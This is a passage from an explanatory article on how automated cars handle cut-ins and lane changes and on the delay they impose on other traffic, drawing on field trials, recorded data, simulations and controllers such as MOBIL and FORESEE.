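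They also left out lane changes, merges and bottlenecks, so these figures do not directly measure the effect of a cut-in. A brief dip in speed consists largely of shorter-period oscillations, which these followers would damp. The dip would probably become shallower and longer at first, and only its slow component could grow. The difference in time gaps is also uncertain. Much of the high-speed automated driving took place on freeways, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that the type of road could partly explain the shorter gaps at these speeds.

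### Automated cars facing a cut-in

Sharma and colleagues tested the response to cut-ins directly in their North Carolina trials. In the 72 trials about choosing a gap, the cars behind used ACC at its shortest setting. In the two example trials, the new follower slowed by 1.5 and 2.3 metres per second, which is closer to the estimates from Gunter and colleagues' models than to the Openpilot calculation.

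In the other 80 trials, both followers used the supervised self-driving software instead of ACC, and a third car running the same software changed lanes at nearly their speed. The followers were either both in Chill or both in Hurry, and the lane changer could be in either setting, which gave four combinations with 19 to 22 trials each. The team wanted to know whether cars in Hurry follow more closely or slow down later. In at least 13 trials, however, the lane changer moved in ahead of the lead car, so neither follower faced a direct cut-in.

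Sharma and colleagues describe the followers' speeds and gaps before the cut-in, but do not compare how much each follower slowed afterwards. When the lane changer's software took over, the standard deviation of speed between trials was 0.67 metres per second for the second follower and 0.43 for the first. Speeds varied more in Hurry than in Chill. The second follower's greater variation could be an early sign of string instability, but the cars were able to travel faster than the lead car and may still have been adjusting their speed. All the trials used one type of automated car at one speed.

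*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) later tested the safety of the Autoware driving software in 108 cut-ins, none of which caused a collision. It rated 98 of the responses "ultra-conservative" by time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. By the smallest gap, only 20 were ultra-conservative and 18 were assertive or aggressive. Neither measure includes the traffic behind, so a car that brakes early and hard can score well on time to collision while sending a larger slowdown upstream.

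### Cars programmed to damp waves

Automated cars can also reduce stop-and-go waves if their developers program them to do so. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this on a ring road with one controlled car among about 20 human drivers. The drivers first produced a wave, which faded when the controlled car began to smooth its speed. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) adds that the wave came back when a human took over the car again. This is strong evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement, but the car has to keep smoothing its speed to prevent the wave from returning.

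A controlled car can damp disturbances easily on a ring road, because all the other traffic follows it around the loop and nobody can change lanes to get around it. On a freeway, it can influence only the traffic behind it, and new disturbances keep arriving from ahead.

Researchers ran a test with 100 cars on Interstate 24. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of freeway traffic by at least 10%, and the cars' ACC used estimates of traffic conditions further downstream. With these estimates, a car can ease off before it reaches a slowdown.

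Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, describe part of the experiment in which one controlled car drove in one of the four lanes. Using roadside cameras, they found smaller oscillations over time and smaller speed differences between vehicles. Korbmacher and colleagues also describe a controller that the project trained by trial and error in simulation and then tested in the fleet. They conclude that it improved flow and made waves less common.

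These results show that automated driving does not have to make waves worse. The benefit is harder to measure than on the ring, because researchers cannot repeat the same rush hour without the controlled cars. The 10% figure was a goal, not a result. Any estimate of energy saved depends heavily on how accurate the project's energy models are.

### Do larger gaps invite more cut-ins?

A car needs room to smooth out a wave. Suppose the traffic ahead alternates between 12 metres per second for 30 seconds and 8 metres per second for 30 seconds. If a car holds a steady 10 metres per second, the gap ahead of it grows by 60 metres and then shrinks again. The normal spacing at that speed is about 27 metres, so two cars could fit into the extra room. If the car only halves the variation, by driving at 11 and 9 metres per second, the gap grows by 30 metres, which is still enough for one car.

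A cut-in uses up some of this room. If the controlled car drives 1 metre per second slower than the car ahead, it takes 27 seconds to regain one normal spacing. If cars move in more often than every 27 seconds, the gap keeps shrinking until the controlled car has to brake as other cars do. An occasional cut-in would do less harm, and the extra room could spare the car behind from braking.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars in 25,906 recordings of 9.1 seconds each, or about 11 per hour of driving. That is one every five and a half minutes, far less often than every 27 seconds. But they counted only cars that entered within 25 metres, so they would have missed some that moved into the far end of a long gap. The recordings also contain little heavy congestion.

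It is unclear whether human drivers experience fewer cut-ins. In the same recordings, Alhuraish and colleagues found 3,172 cut-ins in front of human-driven cars, 4.5 times as many as in front of the Waymo cars, but did not report how many human-driven cars were nearby. If there were more than 4.5 per recording on average, the Waymo cars had the higher rate.

Drivers left less room when they cut in ahead of a Waymo car than ahead of a human-driven car, with median gaps of 7.6 and 9.6 metres respectively. The difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared cases at similar speeds. They suggested that drivers exploit the automated car's caution or trust it to brake smoothly. However, the cars that cut in ahead of a Waymo were also faster than it by a median of 6.9 km/h, compared with 3.8 km/h for those that cut in ahead of a human-driven car. A driver who is pulling away needs less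 room, so the shorter gaps do not necessarily mean that people treat automated cars differently.

In the two seconds after the cut-in, the Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h and the human-driven cars by 1.4 km/h. Both figures are small, and the difference could partly reflect the shorter gaps. Neither figure measures how the traffic further back responded.

How a car uses its gap may matter as much as the gap's length. Openpilot always yields to a car that moves in, and Zhou and Laval think this is why other drivers cut in ahead of ACC so often. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that drivers are less likely to overtake an automated car that also responds to the traffic behind it, but this remains a hypothesis because the paper develops its theory for a single lane and leaves lane changes to future work. On Interstate 24, Hayat and colleagues' controlled car reduced the oscillations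 even though drivers in the neighbouring lanes were free to move in ahead of it.

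## What automated lane changing costs other traffic

A driver who changes lanes usually notices the time saved but rarely sees the delay to the drivers behind, which is the external cost of the lane change. If the driver saves 10 seconds and the drivers behind in the target lane lose 30 seconds in total, the external cost is 30 vehicle-seconds, and traffic as a whole loses 20 vehicle-seconds. Drivers behind in the original lane can gain time because the departing car makes room for them. The net external cost is therefore the time lost in the target lane minus the time gained in the original lane.

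### Moved delay and lost throughput

Suppose two queued lanes lead to a bottleneck that lets one vehicle through every 2 seconds in each lane, and a car moves from the left lane to the right. Everyone behind it in the right lane gets through 2 seconds later, and everyone who was behind it in the left lane gets through 2 seconds earlier. If these two groups are the same size, the gains and losses cancel out, and the lane change shifts delay from the left lane to the right without adding to the total.

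The outcome is worse if the drivers in the left lane cannot close the gap before they reach the bottleneck. A 2-second slot then goes unused, and those drivers save no time. With 300 vehicles still to come in the right lane, the lane change adds 600 vehicle-seconds of delay, or ten minutes in total.

Coifman and Kim explain in *Using Probe Vehicle Data to Understand Bottlenecks and Congestion* why a lane change is most likely to delay other traffic when vehicles are moving freely but close to capacity. If the target lane has spare room, the drivers behind the entering car close up and the slowdown dies out. At capacity there is no spare room, so the slowdown keeps travelling upstream and delays every driver it reaches by one headway (the time between one vehicle and the next). The car also leaves a gap in its original lane. The driver behind that gap is already at free speed and cannot catch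 up, so the gap travels downstream and its capacity is lost. In a slow queue, that driver could speed up and close the gap.

A gap moving downstream can cancel a delay moving upstream if the two meet in the same lane. But the delay from the lane change furthest upstream won't meet a gap unless a vehicle leaves one by exiting the road even further upstream.

Coifman and Kim developed this theory to explain detector records from Interstate 71 in Columbus, Ohio, where the road narrows from four lanes to three. Over six days, the three remaining lanes carried more than 6,000 vehicles per hour in 42 five-minute periods just past the lane drop, and in 116 periods further downstream. The road could evidently carry more traffic than was getting past the lane drop. Vehicles entering from the ramps used some of the difference, so that part of the capacity went to other drivers rather than being lost.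 The individual gaps and slowdowns last only a second or two, too short for the detectors to pick out, so the records fit the theory but don't directly confirm it.

Other work also points to this imbalance. Coifman, Krishnamurthy and Wang (2005) concluded in *Lane-Change Maneuvers Consuming Freeway Capacity* that gains in some lanes do not fully balance losses in others. A pilot study that Coifman, Mishalani and others published in 2006 estimated delay from the number of vehicles entering and leaving a lane. According to Duret and colleagues, it found that an entering vehicle caused more delay than a departing one saved. They also point out that the method left out relaxation. A driver who is still following closely at the end of the study section has not yet lost all the distance they will lose because of the lane change.

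### A measurement from Japanese expressways

Hou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the precise quantification of the impact*, tried to measure the effect of single lane changes on everyone behind. They used recordings of Japanese expressway sections 1.6 to 2.7 km long, which show far more of the traffic upstream than the NGSIM recordings do. Their method works as follows for the target lane, and similarly for the original one:

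1. For every half second, calculate how much further or less far a follower travels than the vehicle ahead of the lane changer. That vehicle's speed already reflects any slowdown from further downstream, so the comparison removes most of the delay that the lane change did not cause.
2. Find the normal range of this difference from the period before the lane change could have affected the follower.
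3. Count the follower as affected only if the difference stays outside the normal range for longer than it ever did beforehand.
4. Add up the part of the difference that lies beyond the edge of the normal range.
5. Repeat this for each vehicle further back until two in a row show no effect, then add the results together.

| | Target lane | Original lane |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the effect (s) | 23.8 | 25.0 |
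| Vehicles affected | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Distance lost or gained by the first follower (m) | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Distance lost or gained by all affected vehicles (m) | −10.8 | +4.7 |

The 10.8 metres is the total distance lost by all the affected vehicles in the target lane, or about 2 metres each. Vehicles in the original lane gained some distance, so the average net loss to other traffic was 6.1 metres per lane change, although some lane changes produced a net gain.

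Dividing the distance by the traffic's speed gives the delay. At 15 metres per second, the target lane lost 0.72 vehicle-seconds and the original lane saved 0.31, for a net delay of 0.41. At 5 metres per second, the same 6.1 metres would mean a delay of 1.2 vehicle-seconds.

This is a very small loss. In the earlier example of a car entering a short gap, each driver behind had to fall back 34.7 metres, until one had room to spare. Many of the Japanese lane changes may have been into much longer gaps, since the recordings include free-flowing traffic as well as congestion. But the method leaves out part of the loss. Suppose a follower drives 1.5 metres per second slower than the vehicle ahead of the lane changer for 23 seconds, and a difference of up to 1 metre per second is normal. The follower loses about 35 metres, but the method counts only the extra 0.5 metres per second, or about 12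 metres. It understates gains in the same way, so the true net loss could be higher or lower than the published figure.

The sample also excludes many of the lane changes that are likely to do the most harm. Hou and colleagues analysed 228 discretionary lane changes, leaving out merges, exits and moves across several lanes. They also excluded cases where a vehicle further upstream later moved into either lane. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of one lane change, but it removes those that prompted other drivers to move over.

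A small average can hide a few lane changes that cause very large delays. Suppose that one lane change in 100 delays other traffic by 600 vehicle-seconds, as in the bottleneck example, and the other 99 cause no delay. The average is then 6 vehicle-seconds, about 15 times the Japanese figure at 15 metres per second. A sample of 228 would probably include about two of these disruptive lane changes, but would still miss most of the delay they cause, because Hou and colleagues used data from the 50 seconds after each lane change. A slowdown that takes 1.6 seconds to pass from one driver to the next would reach only about 31 of the 300 vehicles in that time. The one-in-100 share is an assumption, and nobody can determine the real share from the Japanese data.

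### The argument that automated lane changes reduce efficiency

The case against automated lane changing combines four claims:

1. Automated cars make the drivers behind them slow down when they change lanes.
2. The slowdown grows as it travels upstream.
3. The road then carries fewer vehicles.
4. The loss is larger than it would have been with human drivers.

Field tests support the claim that automated lane changes slow the drivers behind. Mattas and colleagues observed this on Interstate 24 with all three assisted systems they could assess, and Sharma and colleagues also found in their North Carolina trials that drivers slowed when a car moved in ahead of them. Lane changes by human drivers have the same effect, so these results alone don't show that automation makes the slowing worse.

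Whether the slowdown then grows depends mainly on the cars behind the one that changed lanes. Slowdowns have grown in tests of both ACC and human platoons, but those slowdowns did not begin with an automated lane change. As long as most cars have human drivers, the cars behind an automated lane changer will usually be human-driven.

A slowdown can deepen as it spreads back through traffic without adding delay. Every driver behind who eventually returns to a normal spacing loses the same 34.7 metres, whether their speed dipped to 13 metres per second or to zero. A deepening slowdown adds delay only if some drivers fail to close up again, for example because they accelerate slowly and leave a void that is still open at the bottleneck. String instability can therefore make driving much more unpleasant and waste fuel without reducing the number of vehicles that get through.

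The best field evidence that lane changes reduce throughput comes from merges, where flow dropped as human drivers changed lanes more often. The evidence on how automated lane changing affects throughput comes from simulations.

The comparison with human drivers is the hardest part of the argument to test. In the Waymo recordings that Chung and colleagues analysed, human drivers slowed somewhat more often after a Waymo car moved in than after another human did, but traffic conditions may have differed between the two cases. A good comparison would also have to cover whole journeys, because an automated car could disturb traffic more with each lane change and still do less harm overall if it changed lanes less often. It could also do more harm by waiting too long to move over.

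### Simulations of cautious lane changing

Most simulations of automated cars alter both how the cars follow other vehicles and how they change lanes, which makes it hard to tell which affected the traffic. Pelizza, Orsini and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of automated vehicles lane-changing behavior on urban network efficiency*, isolated the effect of lane changing by giving automated cars the same following behaviour as human drivers. They simulated part of Hannover in Germany, with 84 intersections, and raised the automated share from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%.

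The automated cars needed larger gaps to change lanes than human drivers did. Even the most assertive third of them were more cautious than the most cautious human drivers. They also started changing lanes earlier when their lane was about to end, and changed lanes more readily to gain speed or return to the right.

When all cars were automated, the number of lane changes fell by 26.9%, although the cars had more reasons to change lanes. Average travel time rose by 7.35%, or about 21 seconds per trip. In separate runs with much heavier traffic, the maximum flow fell by 3.65% when all cars were automated and by about 2% when half were. In every mixture, the automated cars took longer to reach their destinations than the human-driven ones.

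Pelizza and colleagues think the automated cars were slower because they had to wait longer for an acceptable gap. The lower number of lane changes fits this explanation, but the simulation altered four settings at once, so it does not show how much of the delay came from the larger gaps. The gap setting was based on data from a Hyundai technical centre, but the other three came from a study that had not fitted them to real driving.

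A cautious car can do the most damage if it stops in its lane to wait for a gap. Suppose both lanes carry 1,500 vehicles per hour, so a new gap in the target lane passes the waiting car every 2.4 seconds. A human driver accepts one gap in five and waits 12 seconds on average. A cautious automated car accepts one in 20 and waits 48 seconds. If nobody can get around the waiting car, and the lane carries 1,800 vehicles per hour once the car has gone, the total delay behind it is

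delay = arrival rate × (waiting time)² / (2 × (1 − arrival rate / discharge rate))

with both rates in vehicles per second. A 12-second wait costs the drivers behind 180 vehicle-seconds, and a 48-second wait costs them 2,880. Four times the wait causes 16 times the delay, because more vehicles join the queue and each takes longer to get moving. In this example, accepting a shorter gap and making one driver brake could easily be the better choice for traffic as a whole.

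### Why simulations disagree

Pelizza and colleagues reviewed earlier work with the same traffic simulator, SUMO, including studies by Berrazouane, Kavas-Torris, Lu and their colleagues. The results point in different directions:

| Simulation | Lane changing of automated cars | Following behaviour | Result as automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelizza and colleagues, city | Larger gaps, more attempts | Same as human drivers | Longer trips, lower maximum flow |
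| Berrazouane and colleagues, motorway | Larger gaps | Based on the same earlier study as the gaps | Lower maximum flow |
| Kavas-Torris and colleagues | More frequent lane changes | Different settings for each level of automation | Higher speeds, shorter trips |
| Lu and colleagues, city | Not automated | Shorter gaps, faster reactions | Up to 16% more capacity |

These differences come largely from the researchers' assumptions. Lu and colleagues gave automated cars shorter following gaps and faster reactions, so more of them fit on the road. Kavas-Torris and colleagues let automated cars change lanes more readily, using settings that were not derived from real cars. Berrazouane and colleagues used more cautious settings and found that the motorway carried less traffic.

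Lu's and Pelizza's results could both be right. If shorter following gaps raised capacity by 16% and cautious lane changing then reduced it by 3.65%, the combined effect would be a gain of about 12%. The effects might not combine this way on a real road, where Lyu and colleagues found that automated cars follow less closely than human drivers at low speeds.

The effect of lane changes on traffic also depends on why cars make them. In *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025), connected cars made extra lane changes to form platoons with one another. These lane changes did little harm to the flow while connected cars made up less than 60% of traffic, but above that share they could offset some of the benefit of platooning.

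### Giving weight to other drivers' braking

A car's software can include some of the external cost in its decision. The best-known way to do this is MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *FORESEE*, give the rule as

own gain + p × (gain of the follower in the original lane + gain of the new follower) > threshold

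Each gain is the change in a vehicle's acceleration that the lane change would cause, so it is negative for a driver who would have to brake. The politeness factor p is the weight given to the other two drivers' gains, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as the car's own gain). The threshold, typically 0.2 metres per second squared, prevents lane changes that bring hardly any benefit. A separate safety condition rules out a lane change if the new follower would have to brake too hard.

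Suppose a car would gain 1.0 metre per second squared of acceleration by changing lanes. The car behind it in the original lane would gain 0.3, and the car behind it in the new lane would lose 1.5.

| Politeness factor | Total (m/s²) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Change lanes |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Change lanes |
| 1 | −0.2 | Stay |

MOBIL accounts for only the immediate acceleration of two drivers behind. A lane change that makes one driver brake gently counts the same whether the lane behind that driver is empty or holds 300 vehicles at capacity. A car with a high politeness setting could also wait so long that it blocks its own lane, because the rule doesn't account for the effects of staying.

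Molina-Masegosa and colleagues found another drawback of looking only at nearby vehicles when they simulated a 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction, on which every car used MOBIL with a politeness factor of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 led to more lane changes but did not bring cars closer to their desired speeds, and many soon moved back. When an obstacle blocked the right lane, cars did not look for a gap until they reached it or the queue behind it. In dense traffic this was often too late, and many got stuck.

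### Sharing information and making gaps

An alternative, FORESEE, lets cars exchange information by radio about traffic further ahead. Cars then sort themselves into lanes by desired speed. A fast car can avoid a lane that is clear for the next 100 metres but has a slow truck beyond that, and can leave a blocked lane well before the obstacle.

In a simulation with 20 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, average speed was 87.2 km/h under MOBIL and 91.7 km/h under FORESEE. Flow per lane was therefore about 5% higher under FORESEE, at 1,834 vehicles per hour compared with 1,744, and the cars changed lanes less often. The simulated motorway had no ramps, and vehicles leaving one end re-entered at the other. On a real motorway, drivers also have to reach their exits, which can conflict with sorting by speed.

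FORESEE improves the decision to change lanes but does not send other cars requests to make room. A lane changer could send such a request by radio, and the new follower would open a gap before the lane change. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) mentions trials in live traffic in which prototype automated cars helped human drivers to merge.

If the lane is full, the new follower has to fall back by a normal spacing even when the gap is made in advance, and so does everyone behind. But making the gap early lets the follower fall back slowly. Falling back 34.7 metres at 1 metre per second takes about 35 seconds and requires hardly any braking, and the lane changer can use that time to match the speed of the lane. This could prevent a void and a sharp slowdown, but it cannot remove the delay of one headway if the lane is already at capacity.

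Lyu and colleagues argue that automated cars should respond better to changes in the speed of the vehicle ahead, rather than keep even longer gaps, which would reduce road capacity.

### Spreading lane changes before a bottleneck

Drivers have to leave a lane that ends, but they can do so at different points. In *Improving Traffic Flow Efficiency at Motorway Lane Drops by Influencing Lateral Flows*, Nagalur Subraveti, Knoop and van Arem (2020) simulated a motorway that narrows from three lanes to two. Without control, most drivers left the ending lane in the last 1.3 km. The researchers then used an optimisation program to choose, minute by minute, how many vehicles changed lanes along the 3.3 km before the lane drop.

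| | Total travel time (vehicle-hours) | Increase in flow out of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 77.1 | – |
| Lane changes only away from the ending lane | 72.9 | 4.8% |
| Lane changes in both directions between the two continuing lanes | 71.8 | 4.7% |

The program moved many vehicles out of the ending lane much earlier. It also moved vehicles from the middle lane to the far lane to make room for those coming in. Both parts were necessary. When the road narrowed from two lanes to one, there was no third lane to take the extra traffic, and spreading the lane changes did not reduce travel time.

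Preventing lane changes toward the ending lane achieved most of the improvement in travel time. A road operator could do this with road markings, for example, which would be easier than telling individual drivers when to move. But the program controlled everyone's lane changes in this case too, so markings alone would probably achieve less.

The gains depend on how the model represents the capacity drop. The model lowers the outflow as traffic just upstream gets denser, so any plan that prevents a dense patch will increase the flow. It omits the slow acceleration of lane changers, which is central to Laval and Daganzo's explanation. Including it might make early lane changes look even better, since the lanes still move at similar speeds further upstream. But real drivers would not all follow the advice, and some would use the emptier ending lane to get ahead.

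### When human drivers cancel out the benefit

Wang and colleagues study that last problem in their work on strategic automated vehicles. They model a weaving section, where traffic joins and leaves the highway. Drivers going straight on can stay in the lane next to the ramps and get caught up in that traffic, or bypass it by moving one lane over. Each human driver picks the lane with the shorter delay. In the cases Wang and colleagues examine, too many drivers move over, because they ignore the delay they cause in the other lane.

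A central controller can tell automated cars to stay in the lane next to the ramps, but human drivers may then leave it. Suppose 60% of the drivers in that lane would stay if everyone chose selfishly, and total delay would be lowest if 70% did. If 30% of the cars are automated and they all stay, the lane becomes more crowded and more human drivers leave, until the share staying is back to 60% and total delay is unchanged. Automated cars can raise the share above 60% only if they make up more than 60% of the traffic.

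In one numerical example, total delay began to fall when about 60% of cars were automated, and was lowest at about 70% and above. Between 60% and 70%, the automated cars' costs rose. In another example, where drivers and automated cars gave varying weight to the effects on others, the improvement began at about 75%.

These thresholds are specific to the examples, which use only a few hundred vehicles per hour and simple formulas for delay, but the mechanism is more general. Wherever courteous cars make a lane faster or leave room in it, selfish drivers can move in and use up the benefit. When a courteous car smooths the traffic behind it, that benefit is harder to cancel, although other drivers can still cut in ahead of the car.

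Software that serves only its own passengers could create new problems for other traffic. *Managing lane changing of algorithm-assisted drivers*, by Markakis, Talluri and Tikhonenko, models a car in a blocked lane that has to merge into a dense line of human drivers. Driving faster shortens the trip but makes the car less likely to find a large enough gap. Under some conditions, alternating between high and low speeds gave the shortest average trip, but this would disturb everyone behind.

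Markakis and colleagues worked out limits on the car's speed that make this strategy no longer worthwhile. In their simulations, traffic performed nearly as well as possible under a wide range of conditions. The result is theoretical, but it contradicts the idea that replacing inconsistent human drivers with software would end stop-and-go traffic.

### Who pays for courtesy

A car that waits for a better gap delays its own passengers, while most of the benefit goes to people behind them. A manufacturer that sells cars to individual owners therefore has little reason to program them to wait if buyers prefer a faster trip. Chung and colleagues found that drivers faced this kind of social dilemma in a small share of the lane changes they analysed, even without counting the effects on anyone further back.

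The operator of a large fleet has a somewhat stronger incentive. If a company runs 30% of the cars on a road and they are spread evenly through the traffic, about 30% of the delay from its lane changes falls on its own passengers and the other 70% on people in other vehicles. Regulators could require considerate behaviour from every manufacturer's cars, so that no company loses customers by offering it. A road authority could also charge considerate cars lower tolls, but it would need to know how much delay each one prevents.

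An illustrative calculation shows why that is difficult. It assumes one person per car and values time at $20 an hour, a round figure close to what the US Department of Transportation has recommended per person in recent cost-benefit guidance. The average net delay in the Japanese data, 0.41 vehicle-seconds at 15 metres per second, then costs about a quarter of a cent. The lane change that delays 300 vehicles by 2 seconds each costs $3.33.

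Waiting 10 seconds for a better gap costs the person in the automated car about 6 cents. That is far more than the average lane change costs other traffic, but far less than the $3.33 delay that a lane change can cause. Waiting is worthwhile for traffic as a whole if the chance of such a delay is more than about 1 in 60 and the waiting car does not hold anyone up. The software would have to estimate that chance from how full the target lane is a long way back, too far for the car's own sensors to detect. Roadside detectors or other cars could supply this information.
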